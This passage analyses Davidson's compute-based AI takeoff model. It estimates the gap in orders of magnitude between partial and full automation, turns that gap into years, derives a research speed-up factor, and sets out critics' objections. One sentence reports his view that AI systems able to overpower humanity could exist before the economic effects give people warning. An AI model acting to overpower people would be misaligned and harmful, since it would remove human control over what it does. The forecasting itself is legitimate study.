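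| Estimate | Where it starts | AGI requirement (FLOP) | Gap (OOMs) | Implied 20% mark (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson, best guess | 20% of cognitive tasks by pay | 1e36 | 4 (1 to 8) | 1e32 |
| Davidson, simulated median | 20% of cognitive tasks by pay | varies | 3.3 | varies |
| External reviewer | Easiest paid task for AI | – | more than 4, perhaps more than 8 | – |
| *GATE* | 20%, or the easiest task not yet automated | 3e36 | 5.6 to 5.9 | 4e30 to 8e30 |
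| Early-AGI setting | 20% of cognitive tasks by pay | 3e29 | 2 | 3e27 |
| 2025 revision | 1% of AI research tasks | 2e32 | 6, of which 4 from 20% | 2e28 |
| Korinek and Suh, bounded | – | finite | finite | – |
| Korinek and Suh, unbounded | – | none | infinite | – |

The gaps with definite values differ by about 4 OOMs, as do the 20% marks they imply. The marks are easier to check against existing systems. Grok 4 had between 2e27 and 1.6e28 effective FLOP. Under the early-AGI setting, a model at the top of that range should have been able to do nearly half of all cognitive work in 2025. The tests of paid work make this very hard to believe, so either the requirement or the gap in that setting is probably wrong.

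The 2025 revision is harder to judge. If effective compute has grown by 1.4 OOMs a year since Grok 4, the leading systems had passed 2e28 by the spring of 2026. They could plausibly do a fifth of AI research tasks, but it is more doubtful that they could do a fifth of all cognitive work. A 20% mark of 1e32 easily fits the evidence, but only because no system has come near that much compute.

### From OOMs to years

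The time between partial and full automation is roughly the gap divided by the growth of effective compute:

years = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs per year

Davidson first did this assuming that nobody used AI to improve AI. He also assumed that investment would surge once people recognised AI's economic potential, which in his model happens when AI can do 6% of tasks. World spending on computation for AI would then double about every 3 years, computation per dollar would double every 3 years at first and faster later, and software efficiency would double every 2.2 years. He put the combined growth at about 0.4 OOMs a year.

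Developers can also use a larger share of the world's chips for their biggest training run. He expected that share to triple each year until it reached a limit, raising total growth to about 0.7 OOMs a year during that period. In a gap of 4 OOMs, this extra growth covers about 1 OOM. The other 3 OOMs take about 8 years at 0.4 OOMs a year, so the average over the whole gap is 0.5 OOMs a year.

The one-time increase in the share of chips covers 1 OOM of the gap, so small gaps are much quicker to cross. A gap of 2 OOMs leaves only 1 OOM for the slower kinds of growth and takes two to three years to cross, about a third as long as a gap of 4 OOMs.

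The Full Takeoff Model adds delays and bottlenecks that the simple calculation leaves out, which lengthen the estimate from 8 years to about 12. It then includes AI assistance with research, which shortens the estimate to 5 years. AI assistance therefore makes the transition from partial to full automation about 2.5 times as fast, a larger speedup than a comparison of 8 years with 5 would show.

A short calculation shows where a factor of that size could come from. If AI does a share x of research tasks and people concentrate on the rest, research speeds up by at least:

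speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

The speedup is 1/(1 − x), which is 1.25 times at 20%, 2 times at 50% and 4 times at 75%. Suppose x rises evenly from 20% to 100% as AI crosses the gap, and that progress across the gap speeds up as much as research does. Each small part of the gap then takes 1 − x times as long as it would have without the speedup. This factor falls from 80% to zero and averages 40%, so the whole crossing takes 40% of the original time and is 2.5 times as fast. The first half of the gap takes three quarters of that shortened time.

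The real speed-up could be larger than the formula gives, because AI can do far more work on the automated tasks than people did. Under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, the upper limit is the cube of the formula's result, or 8 times at 50% automation. The speed-up could also be smaller, because research needs equipment and experiments as well as thought. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGI labour with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. Software research could run short of chips for experiments.

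In the full set of simulations, the smaller median gap reduces the time from 5 years to about 4. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work reduces it to about 3. The range is wide:

| Years from 20% to 100% automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations with a median requirement of about 1e31 FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
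| Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

His own judgement is more spread out because he allowed for things the model omits. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance that the crossing takes less than a year, mostly to account for a sudden jump in AI abilities. He also generally lengthened the crossing by about 30%, because organisations need time to deploy AI, move workers and gather data.

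When Davidson changed one input at a time, the AGI training requirement affected the crossing time most, followed by the gap. The reviewer objected that this method could mislead if an input matters much more when the others are not at their defaults.

Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson expected. The next table repeats the division at his average speed and at the growth rates from the section on better methods, without any further speed-up from AI research:

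| Growth of effective compute | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 OOMs a year (Davidson's average) | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 1.0 OOMs a year | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 1.4 OOMs a year | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.3 OOMs a year (top of the range) | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

At 1.4 OOMs a year, a gap of 4 OOMs would take almost exactly Davidson's simulated median time to close. In his simulation, progress starts slowly and speeds up as AI helps with research, whereas this calculation extends a recent trend. If AI assistance multiplied the 1.4 OOM rate by 2.5, closing the gap would take a little over a year. That would count some of the assistance twice, because the measured growth already includes the benefit of developers using AI in their research.

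Money is the main reason to expect slower growth. At 1.4 OOMs a year, crossing 4 OOMs requires a training run with about 56 times as much physical compute. If computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, cheaper hardware covers a factor of about 3, so spending has to rise about 17-fold. If a run at the 20% mark cost $1 billion, the run at the end of the gap would cost about $17 billion, or about $65 billion if the gap were 6 OOMs. Companies might pay that if AI were already doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work, but the longer the gap, the less safe it is to assume constant growth.

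These figures are about what AI could do. Davidson expected its effects on the economy to come more slowly, since caution and regulation delay deployment. This delay could shorten the warning people get. By the time AI is adding $10 trillion a year to the economy, AI in the laboratory may already be much more capable, and he thought it plausible that systems able to overpower humanity would exist before then.

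### Why a wider gap can bring AGI sooner

If the AGI training requirement is held fixed, a wider gap takes longer to cross but brings AGI earlier. The reviewer found this so counter-intuitive that they thought Davidson should point it out wherever it affects a result.

It happens because widening the gap from a fixed top moves the 20% mark down. AI becomes useful sooner, attracts money sooner and starts speeding up research sooner. Let D be the distance in OOMs from the present frontier to the AGI requirement, G the gap and v the growth of effective compute without AI's help. If AI's help makes growth 2.5 times as fast inside the gap and has no effect before it:

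years to AGI = (D − G) ÷ v + G ÷ (2.5 × v) = (D − 0.6 × G) ÷ v

Every extra OOM of gap replaces an OOM at normal speed with one at 2.5 times that speed. Suppose the frontier is at 1e28 FLOP, AGI needs 1e36 and v is 1 OOM a year:

| Gap (OOMs) | Years from 20% to AGI | Years to AGI, requirement fixed at 1e36 | Years to AGI, 20% mark fixed at 1e32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
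| 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The last column shows the opposite result. If the 20% mark is held fixed, a wider gap raises the AGI requirement and AGI arrives later. The effect of a wider gap therefore depends on which end is already known. In 2023, forecasters had an estimate of the AGI requirement from the biological anchors but little idea of where the 20% mark was, so it made sense to fix the AGI requirement. As AI approaches the 20% mark, that mark will become easier to observe, and a wide gap will then be a reason to expect AGI later.

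Help from weaker AI makes Davidson's dates noticeably earlier. With a requirement of 1e36 and a gap of 4 OOMs, the biological anchors method gives 2050 for transformative AI, while his model gives 2044 for full automation, a more demanding milestone. With a requirement of 1e39 and a gap of 6 OOMs, the dates are 2062 and 2050. He concluded that for AGI not to arrive before 2060, the requirement would probably have to be very large and the gap narrow, because weaker systems would speed up the rest of the work if the gap were wide.

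He also thought that three beliefs are hard to hold together: that AI short of AGI will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, that AGI doesn't need an enormous amount of compute, and that AGI will arrive decades after such AI. AI that valuable would attract so much investment and speed up research so much that developers would reach a moderate compute requirement for AGI within about ten years.

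Critics accept that these results follow from the model but doubt that they describe the world. A simulation can change the gap and hold every other input fixed, whereas in reality the cause of a wide gap may affect other inputs too. If the gap is wide because the later tasks are hard to automate, the same difficulty could keep AI from taking over much of AI research, so that AI speeds up growth less. In the formula above, if the gap is 7 OOMs instead of 4 and AI makes growth only 1.25 times as fast instead of 2.5, AGI arrives after 6.6 years instead of 5.6, even though the requirement is the same. The wider gap brings AGI sooner only if the average speed-up stays above about 1.5.

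Another objection is about the curve below 20%, where making the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest ones easier. In the simulation, moving the AGI requirement from 1e36 to 1e39 while keeping the 20% mark at 1e32 brings the surge in investment forward by about two and a half years. With a modified curve that leaves the early marks where they were, crossing the 7 OOMs takes 11 years instead of 8.6. The original curve is reasonable when one knows nothing else about the tasks, since tasks that are spread out above 20% are probably spread out below it as well. But a forecaster who has learned something specific about the hardest tasks should be able to raise or lower their requirements without moving the rest of the curve.

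The critics also describe a scenario that contradicts the claim about the three beliefs. In it, AI automates a set of easy tasks, and progress then stalls because nobody has good data for the rest. Investors lose interest, so training runs stop growing. AGI might then need only a moderate amount of compute and still arrive decades after the first useful systems. The model can't produce this scenario because it doesn't include data constraints or a collapse in investment. Davidson lists both omissions among its limitations.

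His argument about investment still applies here to some extent. If AI were already worth trillions of dollars a year, companies would have a strong incentive to collect the missing data, and a collapse in funding would be surprising. A stall is more believable earlier, when AI can do 5% of the work and its sales are still disappointing. But then most of the delay would come before AI reaches 20%, so it would postpone AGI without lengthening the time from 20% to full automation.
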